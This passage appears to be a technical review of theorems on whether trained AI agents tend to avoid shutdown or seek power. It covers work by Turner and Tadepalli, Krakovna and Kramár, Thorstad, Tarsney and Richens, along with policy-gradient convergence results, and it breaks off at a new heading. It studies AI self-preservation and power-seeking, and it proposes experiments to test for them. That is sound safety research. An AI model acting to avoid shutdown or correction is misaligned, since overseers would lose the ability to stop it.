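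The exchange works for any state whose discounted visits add up to more than one. If the agent can reach a state in k steps and then stay there for ever, the total is γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A state one step away qualifies at any positive γ. γ must exceed about 0.82 for a state ten steps away and about 0.97 for one a hundred steps away.

If n states qualify, each goal that leads the agent to accept shutdown can be matched with n goals that lead it to avoid shutdown, none of which is matched with any other goal. The agent therefore avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set, which is at least 80% when four states qualify. The general theorem behind this step is from Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, and it also covers procedures that are not optimal.

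Krakovna and Kramár list six simplifying assumptions, and the proof contains two more. Most of them pass over one of the four ways in which real training departs from a search for the best policy:

| Assumption | Departure it passes over | What real training may do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal | Local steps | Small updates may build a bundle of habits that no simple goal describes |
| Training picks the goal at random from the compatible set | A start that is not neutral | The initial network may be much closer to some goals than to others |
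| States and actions are finite in number | Finite training | A run may visit only a tiny part of a very large environment |
| Rewards are never negative | None | This restricts the learned goal, not the way training reaches it |
| The discount factor is high | On-policy data | A policy gets little practice with late rewards if its own episodes end early |
| The new state leads to no state seen in training | On-policy data | The policy's own behaviour decides which states count as seen |
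| Behaviour in training is optimal for the goal (in the proof) | Finite training | A run may stop while the policy still makes mistakes |
| Behaviour in the new state is optimal for the goal (in the proof) | On-policy data | The agent has no experience of where its actions there lead |

The assumption about behaviour in the new state matters most for planning. To act optimally for a goal in a state it has never visited, an agent generally has to work out consequences it has not experienced. The theorem therefore assumes something close to planning and derives persistence from it.

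The proof also requires that rewards be non-negative and that the shutdown state be absent from training. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can collect rewards in other states repeatedly, so non-negative rewards favour continuing. If each step instead carries a small negative reward, which is a common way to encourage speed, stopping early can be the best policy. If developers include shutdowns in training and reward the agent for accepting them, exchanging the rewards can produce a goal that no longer fits the training record, and the proof fails.

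The random choice of a goal is the least plausible assumption. In CoinRun, countless reward functions match the training levels and are arbitrary elsewhere. The trained agents headed for the end of unfamiliar levels, which an agent with a goal drawn at random from this compatible set would almost never do. This result shows that training does not sample goals evenly. The theorem could still be right about shutdown, because its conclusion concerns only that one choice.

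### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but disputes its use in arguments for catastrophe. Those arguments need a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain values so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power. Showing that something would be useful to an agent doesn't establish this claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly says that the argument needs an account of how agents balance conflicting goals.

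Thorstad's premise-shifting objection is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, not disempowering humanity. Avoiding shutdown at most explains why an agent already bent on disempowering humanity would be hard to stop. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. POWER is the ability to achieve goals, and an agent can want that ability in order to save whales. Disempowering people might even remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with, a point he takes from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. The objection is sound against the claim about catastrophe, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim about persistence.

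Thorstad's Dreamland example challenges the counting by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states from which the agent can never return. Suppose that Dreamland has 97 states and the two rooms have three between them in which the agent can stay. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the state with the highest reward is in Dreamland 97% of the time. A patient agent would then usually go there and stay, so developers could remove the threat by giving agents a Dreamland.

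A defender of the theorems could reply that an intelligent agent would see that the dream states are all very similar and value them about equally. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent wants, and the original argument against shutdown also relied on that number. Krakovna and Kramár's share has the same weakness. If someone describes one of the four qualifying states as ten nearly identical ones, n rises from 4 to 13 and the share from 80% to 93%, though nothing the agent would care about has changed. The example shows that the count depends on the description. It doesn't show that shutdown is attractive, because real alternatives to shutdown can still differ in ways that matter to an agent.

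Thorstad's remaining objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent in the eight-state environment does best to shut down if it values shutdown at 3, both inner states of the left room at 2, both inner states of the right room at 1 and everything else at 0. If it maximizes average reward, shutdown is the single best place in only about 19% of the possible reassignments of those numbers. But the agent acts on its own values, and the other 81% matter only if training could easily have given it one of those assignments instead. Thorstad compares this to his own preference for helping an old lady across the street over robbing her. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her multiplies the permutations that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

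Counting arguments about policies have this same problem with weights, and the theorems don't solve it. Thorstad's positive claim is weaker. He expects a superintelligent system with imperfect moral learning and training data to conclude reliably that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. Part of his evidence is a conversation in which GPT-4o rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is limited evidence of what it would do as an agent after long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. Thorstad also grants that rewards and goals may go somewhat wrong without anyone noticing.

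### Tarsney's partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney responds to criticism by Thorstad and Gallow. He agrees that the existing theorems assume too much about agents' goals and environments, and he replaces Markov decision processes with decision trees, which are diagrams of successive choices and chance events that end in outcomes. His agent maximizes expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much it values each outcome. Its values are random in the weak sense that no outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, every pattern of values is possible, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

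Tarsney measures power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one option offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually satisfies at least the weaker condition, because an agent that survives can do nothing and so, with some idealization, get the same result as if it had been destroyed. An agent may even accept a loss or a risk to gain power. This supports the intuition behind instrumental convergence without counting states.

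Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents tend to prefer. Suppose there are ten outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 0.92. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the second, which gives it 0.25 rather than 0.11.

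Predictions are firmer when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most expected utility maximizers will want this unless seeking it has large downsides or their prospects are already good. Tarsney thinks convergence may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other ways of living. He also does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he accepts that training may reliably give them values that make them uninterested in power.

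The two accounts are compatible. Thorstad's objections do not refute the conclusion that survival is useful for most goals in these models, and Tarsney gives it firmer support. Neither gives the probability that a trained system has one of those goals.

### From "optimal for most rewards" to "produced by training"

Each of these theorems assumes an optimizer. Turner and colleagues' agents are optimal for a given reward function, Krakovna and Kramár's agent is optimal for the goal it has learned, and Tarsney's agent maximizes expected utility. None of the proofs includes a learning rule, a limited number of episodes or an initial network.

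To conclude that training produces persistence, one would have to show that a finite run of updates yields a network that behaves like an optimizer of some goal, at least when someone might switch it off. One would also need to know how likely training is to reach the goals that favour persistence. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

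Krakovna and Kramár's formula shows how much those probabilities matter. Suppose training is k times as likely to reach a goal that accepts shutdown as to reach each of its n partners. If nothing else in the set matters, the chance of avoiding shutdown is n/(n + k). With four partners, that chance is 80% when k is 1 but 29% when k is 10, and the theorem does not determine k.

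## Theorems that require less than optimality

The counting step in Krakovna and Kramár's argument comes from a theorem by Turner and Tadepalli, who also apply it to training by treating a whole training run as a procedure that takes a reward function and returns a trained policy. The comparable result for planning is a 2025 theorem about agents that are competent at many goals without being optimal at them.

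### Retargetable procedures

Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes an input θ and produces an outcome, possibly with some randomness. They compare two sets of outcomes, A and B, such as dying and surviving, and write f(A | θ) for the probability that the procedure ends in A. If θ is a reward function, one can rearrange it by giving the same rewards to different outcomes. Let φ·θ be the result of the rearrangement φ. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some φ turns every input that favours A into one that favours B:

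$$f(A\mid\theta) > f(B\mid\theta)\ \Rightarrow\ f(B\mid\varphi\cdot\theta) > f(A\mid\varphi\cdot\theta)$$

It is n-fold retargetable if n different rearrangements do this, all the rearranged inputs are among those under consideration, and different inputs or rearrangements never produce the same rearranged input. Then, by the same matching as in Krakovna and Kramár's argument, at least n times as many rearrangements of any given input favour B as favour A.

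Their smallest example is a moment in Pac-Man with three possible endings. A ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and gets an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, and the table shows how four kinds of agent behave under each. The maximizer picks the ending with the highest value, and the minimizer picks the one with the lowest. The Boltzmann agent picks each ending with probability proportional to e raised to its value, so it usually picks the best one. The satisficer picks at random among the endings worth at least 3.

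| Apple | Cherry | Death | Maximizer | Minimizer | Boltzmann agent's chance of survival | Satisficer's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | survives | dies | over 0.999 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | survives | dies | over 0.999 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | survives | survives | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | survives | survives | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | dies | survives | 0.007 | 0.5 |
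| 0 | 5 | 10 | dies | survives | 0.007 | 0.5 |

The maximizer survives under four assignments and dies under two. Swapping death's value with the apple's or the cherry's turns either fatal assignment into one that favours survival, so the maximizer is 2-fold retargetable. The minimizer, which picks the lowest-valued outcome rather than the highest, also survives under four assignments. The satisficer favours survival under two assignments and death under none. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected values of the available outcomes, provided B contains n copies of A in the sense of the earlier theorems.

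An agent that picks each of the three endings with probability 1/3 also qualifies. It survives two times in three whatever the values are, so no input makes death more likely than survival, and the definition is met trivially. An agent that always runs into the ghost does not qualify, because every input leads to death and no rearrangement changes that.

The random agent is retargetable in this technical sense even though it ignores its reward completely. It is also more capable than it sounds, because it picks a random ending and then brings it about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random.

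### Learning by trial and error

Their bandit learner is closer to real training. A bandit is a task with a single repeated choice, here among five actions with fixed rewards. The learner tries an action other than its current favourite with probability ε. After T trials it settles on the best action it has found. Turner and Tadepalli show that this is the truly best action with a probability of at least

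$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)^T$$

With ε = 0.1 and 100 trials, that is 92%. Let A contain one action and B the other four. If the rewards lead the learner to settle on the action in A, swapping that action's reward with the reward of any action in B makes the learner settle on the B action instead. The learner is therefore 4-fold retargetable, and at least 80% of the rearrangements of the rewards either favour B or favour neither set.

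This requires only that the learner find the best action more often than not, so the learner need not be close to optimal. The formula guarantees that it does so after 28 trials at ε = 0.1, but guarantees nothing at ε = 0, however long the learner runs.

The theorem's prediction also depends on whether the reward steers actions or final outcomes. Suppose an agent has five possible first actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. The other four actions lead to death, so a procedure that is retargetable over actions tends to produce an agent that dies. Most of the final outcomes the agent could reach require it to be alive, so a procedure that is retargetable over final outcomes tends to produce an agent that climbs down. Both predictions apply the theorem correctly. Anyone who uses it to predict survival therefore has to show that training steers the agent's long-run results, not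 only its immediate choices.

The theorem also covers a learner that draws k endings at random and keeps the best, which is a crude model of limited exploration. In Pac-Man with two draws, this learner favours survival under the usual four of the six assignments. But the theorem requires every ending to be equally likely on each draw, and the endings of a policy's own episodes are not. Suppose the policy's habits lead the learner to the ghost in 90% of its draws and to each fruit in 5%. With two draws it then ends in death more often than not under all six assignments, because even when death is worth least, both draws are deaths 81% of the time. With seven draws it favours survival when death is worth least. With fourteen it also favours survival when death has the middle value, which restores the four-to-two pattern.

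### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli work through a larger case in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for learning programs because it seldom gives reward. To leave the first room, the player needs a key that is in the room. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether a trained policy will leave that room within 1,000 steps. Leaving counts as power-seeking in their sense because it keeps more possible futures open.

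An ideal maximizer usually leaves. If the reward can assign any number to any final screen, this follows because far more final screens are possible for a player who has left than for one who has stayed. It also holds for a simpler reward, set by only four numbers, that adds a fixed amount for each item the player holds at the end. A player who stays can finish with the key or with nothing, while one who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. At least three times as many rearrangements of the four numbers therefore favour leaving as favour staying.

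By contrast, DQN, the DeepMind algorithm that learned to play many Atari games in 2015, scored zero on this game in published tests, so it never picked up even the first key. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it would stay in the first room under every item-based reward, because a learner that never obtains an item receives zero reward in every episode, whichever of these rewards is used. The theorem therefore does not apply to DQN, just as it does not apply to the agent that always runs into the ghost. The inference covers only rewards for items, and a reward for moving towards the key might produce a different result.

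Turner and Tadepalli then imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If its policy stays in the first room under some positive item values, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values makes the agent leave to get the sword, so the algorithm is retargetable. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that returns to promising places it has already reached and explores from there, can find much more of the level. They say it is "probably" good at exploring under such rewards and so more retargetable still, but they don't test it.

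The prediction should therefore strengthen as exploration improves, and the paper predicts that algorithms will generally become more retargetable as they become more useful. If a designer rewards only a game's starting position, any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay there. If the designer moves the reward to the end of the game, a weak algorithm will still stay near the start, while a strong one will learn to finish the game.

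If a trained agent shows no tendency to avoid shutdown, it may never have found a way to do so, and in that case its behavior is little evidence about a successor that explores better. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli gave this explanation for why the agents of the time were not dangerous. They also speculated that advanced training would produce power-seeking policies for most settings of the reward. Better exploration supports only part of that claim. It lets rewards steer the agent to more outcomes, but the theorem still counts reward functions without weighting them by how likely they are.

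The starting network also matters, and the analysis assumes it is the same in every run. If no item has any value, rearranging the values changes nothing, and the network's initial tendencies keep the agent in the first room.

### The finite-time conjecture and the stated limits

The bandit result applies after a finite number of trials. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture, but do not prove, a general theorem of that kind. Under "rather mild conditions", they expect that if a procedure approaches a limit as it runs for longer, and that limit has the tendency towards B, then the procedure has the tendency from some finite step onwards. Value iteration, which eventually finds an optimal policy, would then tend to produce power-seeking policies after a long but finite run, and the effect of its random starting values would become negligible.

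The satisficer in the Pac-Man table is indifferent under four assignments. A learner could approach its behaviour while always favouring death slightly under those four, by one percentage point, then a tenth of a point, and so on. At every finite step, the learner would favour death under four assignments and survival under two, although its limit never favours death. A proof would need conditions that exclude cases like this.

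Even a proven version would not bound the number of steps, which could be more than any real training run uses. It would also help only where the limit is known to have the tendency. A proof about value iteration would not apply to a policy-gradient run, which learns only from its own episodes.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" states that its results do not prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world, and it lists cases in which the results are not concerning. An AI may be aligned with human interests, such as a map-making robot that people want to prevent its own deactivation. The decision procedure may not be retargetable, or may be retargetable only over actions. The paper also leaves open how to apply the theorem to environments that have infinitely many states and are only partly observed by the agent, as many real environments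 are.

The count also fails, as Krakovna and Kramár's does, if developers only ever reward accepting shutdown, because the set of rewards being considered then excludes the rearranged ones.

### A theorem about world models

Like the theorems about optimal policies, the retargetability theorem has no bearing on planning. The theorem on planning addresses an older question, which is whether an agent can pursue many goals without learning how its environment works. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit internal representation, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently general agent cannot avoid learning one. (The paper is also known as *General agents need world models*.)

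*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and several other things. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly, for any bounded-error approximation of the probability P that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.

The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and always chooses the same action for the same input. A simple goal is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

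The agent must meet a regret bound, a limit on how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

$$P(\text{agent achieves the goal}) \ \geq\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves the goal})$$

The failure rate δ lies between 0 and 1. If the best possible policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. It must come this close to optimal for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small subset of n goals.

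The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities must not change, the agent must observe it fully, and every state must be reachable from every other.

### How to read a model out of a policy

The proof is a procedure for questioning the agent. Suppose that pressing a button restarts a machine with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to learn this number from the robot's choices alone. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

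- the low goal: step left first, then press the button ten times with at most k restarts
- the high goal: step right first, then press the button ten times with more than k restarts

The robot's first step shows which goal it is pursuing. For k = 2, the low goal has a 38% chance of success and the high goal 62%, so an optimal robot steps right. For k = 3, the chances are 65% and 35%, so it steps left. The observer raises k from 0 to 10 and records that the robot switches direction at 3. Dividing 3 by 10 gives an estimate of 0.3.

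An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but with δ = 0.5 it can pursue the less likely goal only if that goal is at least half as likely as the other. The switch can then come at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

Repeating this for every state, action and result yields a model of the whole environment. Richens and colleagues prove that its error satisfies

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \ \leq\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

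where P̂ is the estimate and n the goal depth. Take an event with a true probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals up to depth 101, which allows fifty trials of the action. The bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, so the estimate must lie between roughly 0.43 and 0.57. At depth 401 the bound halves to 0.037. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate still has a bound of 0.22 at depth 101, and it falls towards zero as the depth grows.

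For rare events, the bound can exceed the probability itself. With a true probability of 0.01, δ = 0.1 and depth 101, the bound is about 0.015, so such an agent need not distinguish a 1% risk from no risk.

The theorem does not apply to agents that are competent only at one-step goals. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to give the desired result, not the probabilities themselves. If one action works 90% of the time and another 60%, the best choice is the same as if the figures were 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at all such goals even though its policy implies no bounds on the underlying probabilities. Their result therefore gives no reason to expect a world model in a system whose training rewards only immediate results.

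The extraction was also tested on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agent trained on more data, it handled deeper goals and the recovered model became more accurate, with an average error that shrank in proportion to 1/√n. At every depth the agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the regret bound. The extraction still worked because the agent's average performance was good, which suggests that the premise is stricter than it needs to be, at least in a small environment. The training data came from a random policy, so the experiment does not show what an agent learns from its own episodes.

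### From a world model to planning

An agent can have a world model in this sense without using it to plan. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, they prove that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it for anything. Their procedure uses only the agent's choices, and in the button example the observer does the counting and comparing. An enormous table listing a good action for every goal and every history would involve no planning, like the fixed probabilities in the three-room example. Yet it would meet the regret bound, and an observer could extract an accurate world model from it.

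No real system could store such a table. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n. A finite network that handles goals it never met in training must compress the table somehow, and learning the environment's rules and working out actions from them is one way to do it. This is a better argument for planning than the claim that planners earn the most reward. It is still informal, and a network could also compress with shortcuts that work for most goals, so direct evidence of planning has to come from inside trained networks.

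Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that the agent observes only in part. Random choice matters in practice because language models usually sample their outputs. For such agents, δ must be below one half. In the button example, a robot that flips a coin between the low and high goals succeeds half the time, which is always at least half of the best possible success rate. It therefore meets the requirement at δ = 0.5, but its choices reveal nothing about the machine. When δ is below one half, the extraction works but is less precise. For the event with probability 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 101, the error bound rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

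Another improvement is that the goals can be simpler. The low goal with k = 3 accepts 176 different sequences of restarts and failures. Cifuentes shows that competence at goals with only two alternative sequences is enough, and the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

The theorem has little bearing on persistence because it requires every state to be reachable from every other, and an agent cannot leave a permanent shutdown state. The proof therefore excludes the very event that arguments about persistence concern. An agent might satisfy the theorem for everything that happens while it is running without having learned anything about what switches it off.

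### Checking the premises against a training run

Nobody can confirm that a large network is optimal, but researchers can test most of the premises of these theorems, at least in part.

| Premise | Test | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training finds the outcomes that the theorem counts | Search the training episodes for them | Another run may find different ones |
| Moving the reward moves the result | Exchange two rewards and retrain from the same start | Each exchange costs a full training run |
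| Developers might use the exchanged reward | Study which rewards developers use | No training run can settle this |
| The agent's success rate is within δ of the best possible | Compute the best policy in a small environment, or compare with the best known agent | If the best known agent is not optimal, the comparison makes δ look too small |
| The agent handles long goals | Set tasks with alternatives and increasing depth | A good average can hide goals on which it always fails |
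| Every state stays reachable | Look for irreversible steps | Real environments contain many |

Swapping rewards is the most informative test for persistence. Researchers could train two copies of a model from the same starting point, rewarding one for finishing a task despite an interruption and the other for stopping when interrupted. If each copy learns the behaviour it was rewarded for, training is retargetable between these two outcomes, and the number of plausible rewards that favour persistence becomes relevant. If both copies persist, the reward doesn't explain the behaviour, and researchers can next examine the starting network or what the copies tried during training.

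## What is proved about policy-gradient training

Turner and Tadepalli's bandit learner mixes in random actions, whereas a policy-gradient learner explores only through the actions its current policy samples. Since 2019, several groups have proved under what conditions policy-gradient training reaches an optimal policy and how long it can take.

Most of these proofs concern tabular policies, which store a separate adjustable number θ(s, a) for every action in every state. The softmax rule makes each action's probability in a state proportional to e^θ(s, a). Many of the proofs also assume exact gradients, so every update follows the true gradient instead of an estimate from sampled episodes. Real training never has exact gradients, but if a method is slow even with them, sampling noise can't be the cause.

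### Conditions for reaching the optimum

For a softmax table, the exact gradient of the expected return V is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;A(s,a)$$

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time the policy spends in state s, and A(s, a) is the advantage, or how much more action a earns than the policy's average in that state. Because the formula multiplies these factors, a valuable behaviour gets almost no reinforcement if its situation is rare or the policy seldom tries it. Suppose an agent spends 1% of its time in situations where someone is about to interrupt it, prevents the interruption 1% of the time, and earns 0.5 more than average when it does. The product is 0.00005. If an ordinary situation takes up half of the agent's time, and an action there has a probability of 50% and an advantage of 0.2, the product is 0.05, a thousand times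 larger.

Return is not a concave function of the policy's parameters, so gradient ascent could in principle stop at a suboptimal local maximum. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that softmax policy gradient still converges to an optimal policy if the gradients are exact, the steps are small, and training starts some episodes in every state. They proved convergence only in the limit, with no bound on the number of updates needed.

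The condition about starting states matters a great deal. Agarwal and colleagues measure coverage with the distribution mismatch coefficient:

$$D = \max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

The numerator is the share of time an optimal policy spends in state s, and μ(s) is the probability that training starts an episode there. In the three-room example, D is infinite if every episode starts in room one, since the optimal policy also passes through rooms two and three. If episodes start in each room equally often, D is at most 3 for the rooms. For two variants of policy gradient, one of which penalizes very small probabilities, they prove bounds on the number of updates, and these bounds grow with D².

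Agarwal and colleagues also show that, without coverage, the gradient can be tiny even when the policy is far from optimal. In their example, an agent must choose the right one of four actions in each state along a chain, and only the far end gives a reward. If the policy gives the right action less than a 25% chance in every state, the gradient is exponentially small in the length of the chain. A small gradient can therefore mean that training is nearly finished or that it has hardly begun. Other algorithms, which deliberately seek out unfamiliar states, solve the same chain with a manageable number of samples, so the difficulty comes from policy-gradient methods rather than the task.

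### How much the starting policy matters

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, supplied the missing rate. For a bandit with K arms, rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, the expected reward after t exact updates falls short of the best arm's by at most

$$\frac{5}{c^2\,t}$$

where c is the lowest probability that the best arm has at any point in training. If training starts from equal probabilities, c is at least 1/K and the bound becomes 5K²/t. With ten arms, the shortfall is then at most 0.05 after 10,000 updates. With 100,000 arms, about the number of tokens a language model chooses from, the bound would need 500 billion updates to reach 0.1. Developers never start a language model from equal probabilities, and pretraining does much of the exploring before any reward arrives.

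The constant c hides most of the difficulty, as a bandit with three arms and rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 makes clear. Mei and colleagues compare two starting policies that both choose the worst arm 94% of the time:

| Starting probabilities | Upward push on the best arm | Upward push on the second-best arm | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.01, 0.94 | 0.042 | 0.007 | Close to optimal after 100 updates |
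| 0.01, 0.05, 0.94 | 0.009 | 0.038 | Over 7,000 updates before it escapes the second-best arm |

The push on each arm is its probability times its advantage. In the second row, the average reward starts at 0.149, so both good arms have large advantages, but the second-best arm is five times as likely as the best arm, and its probability grows much faster. Once it dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9, and the best arm has an advantage of only about 0.1 and a very small probability.

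Suppose the best arm stands for planning, the second-best for a habit that earns 90% as much, and the worst for failing the task. A developer who stops after 1,000 updates would get the planner from the first start and the habit from the second, and both would score well. For the second start, the argument that training produces planning because planning earns the most would be correct about the limit but wrong about the deployed policy.

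Mei and colleagues also prove that the 1/t rate can't be improved for this method except in its constant, so halving the shortfall eventually takes about twice as many updates. For tasks with many states, they prove an upper bound on the shortfall that also shrinks as 1/t, again provided that training starts some episodes in every state.

### Long horizons

Agarwal and colleagues had conjectured that plain softmax policy gradient could be exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved an even worse result. They construct an environment with at most three actions per state in which training needs at least

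$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring the average shortfall in return down to 0.07. |𝒮| is the number of states, η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants whose values they leave out. The result holds for γ above 0.96 and small step sizes, even though training has exact gradients, starts from equal probabilities for all actions and begins episodes in every state equally often. The number 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead reward still matters. Moving γ from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the horizon from 50 to 100 and squares the exponent, so an exponent of 4 would become 16.

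The slowness compounds along a chain of key states. The time each state takes to settle is at least proportional to the time taken by the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

For the agent in the three rooms that starts with a 10% chance of continuing, the average update makes continuing in room one rarer while the later rooms are untrained. The longer this decline lasts, the longer recovery takes. When a small probability p starts to rise again, each update raises it by an amount proportional to p², so recovery takes a time roughly proportional to 1/p. An action whose probability has fallen to one in 10,000 takes about a hundred times as long to recover as one that has fallen to one in 100.

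Arguments for persistence depend on the same long horizons. In Krakovna and Kramár's theorem, a state a hundred steps away counts in favour of avoiding shutdown only if γ exceeds about 0.97, which is within the range of Li and colleagues' result. Raising γ makes persistence optimal for more reward functions, but also increases the worst-case time plain policy gradient needs to reach an optimal policy. That worst case comes from an artificial environment, which must have at least a constant times (1 − γ)⁻⁶ states, and nobody has shown that tasks involving interruption resemble it. If preventing an interruption brings reward within a few steps, plain policy gradient may learn it quickly at any γ.

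#### Natural gradients

The natural policy gradient rescales each update to cancel the effect of how often the policy visits the state and how likely it is to take the action. For a softmax table, it multiplies each action's probability by e^(ηA/(1−γ)) and then normalizes the probabilities in that state to sum to 1. A rare action's probability therefore grows by the same factor as that of a common action with the same advantage in that state. In the three-armed bandit, starting from probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94 with the same step size of 0.4, the best arm becomes 99 times as likely as the second-best after about 155 updates.

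Agarwal and colleagues prove that with exact gradients, equal starting probabilities and a large enough step size, this method comes within ε of the optimal return after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, however many states there are. For ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 updates at γ = 0.9 and 200,000 at γ = 0.99. The bound still grows with the horizon, though modestly, and it no longer includes the coefficient D. This is close to a proof of the optimality step for tabular behaviour, but it assumes that the exact advantage of every action is available, including actions the agent has never taken.

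#### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, with a weight τ. Mei and colleagues prove that it speeds up convergence from a 1/t rate to an exponential one, because no action's probability can shrink towards zero. In a bandit, the policy then converges to a mixture of arms, with each arm's probability proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is its reward. With τ = 0.1 and rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the policy picks the best arm 73% of the time and the second-best 27%. At τ = 0.02 it picks the best arm 99% of the time, but converges more slowly. For a two-stage method that switches the bonus off once the best arm is in the lead, their bound on the length of the first stage grows like e^(1/τ).

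The bonus can also give an agent a small incentive to keep running. In the version that Mei and colleagues analyse, the agent collects the bonus at every step and stops collecting it once switched off. With two actions, τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, an agent that chooses at random forever collects about 0.69 in discounted bonuses, which could outweigh a small reward for stopping. Many practical implementations avoid this effect by applying the bonus only to the current step's choice and leaving it out of the return.

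### Twenty correct actions in a row

Exact gradients contain information about success even when success is extremely unlikely, but sampled gradients contain none until the agent succeeds. If a task gives a reward only for 20 correct choices in a row, with two options each time, an agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. An agent that is right 90% of the time at each step succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, about 12%.

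| Chance of the correct action at each step | Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,050,000 | 0.0015% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 | 1.3% |
| 90% | 1 in 8 | 87% |

The last column matters for methods such as GRPO, which learn nothing from a group in which every attempt fails equally. The first agent would need tens of thousands of groups to get one it can learn from, while the last agent learns from most of its groups.

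The example also affects the argument for persistence, because avoiding an interruption benefits the agent only through the reward it can get afterwards. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, and preventing an interruption at the start reduces reward by 0.01. For the agent that is right half the time, the expected reward from continuing is about a millionth, so the updates push it towards accepting the interruption. For the agent that is right 90% of the time, the expected reward is 0.12, so the updates push it towards preventing the interruption. Reinforcement for persistence could be absent for most of a training run and appear only when the agent becomes competent, in which case a test of a half-trained agent would not detect it.

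Small acts of persistence do not face this obstacle, since an agent may need only one action to carry on after being asked to stop. Longer chains of actions are more likely to succeed with an exploration method such as Go-Explore, or with any starting policy that already gets most steps right.

### Learning from samples: committal behaviour

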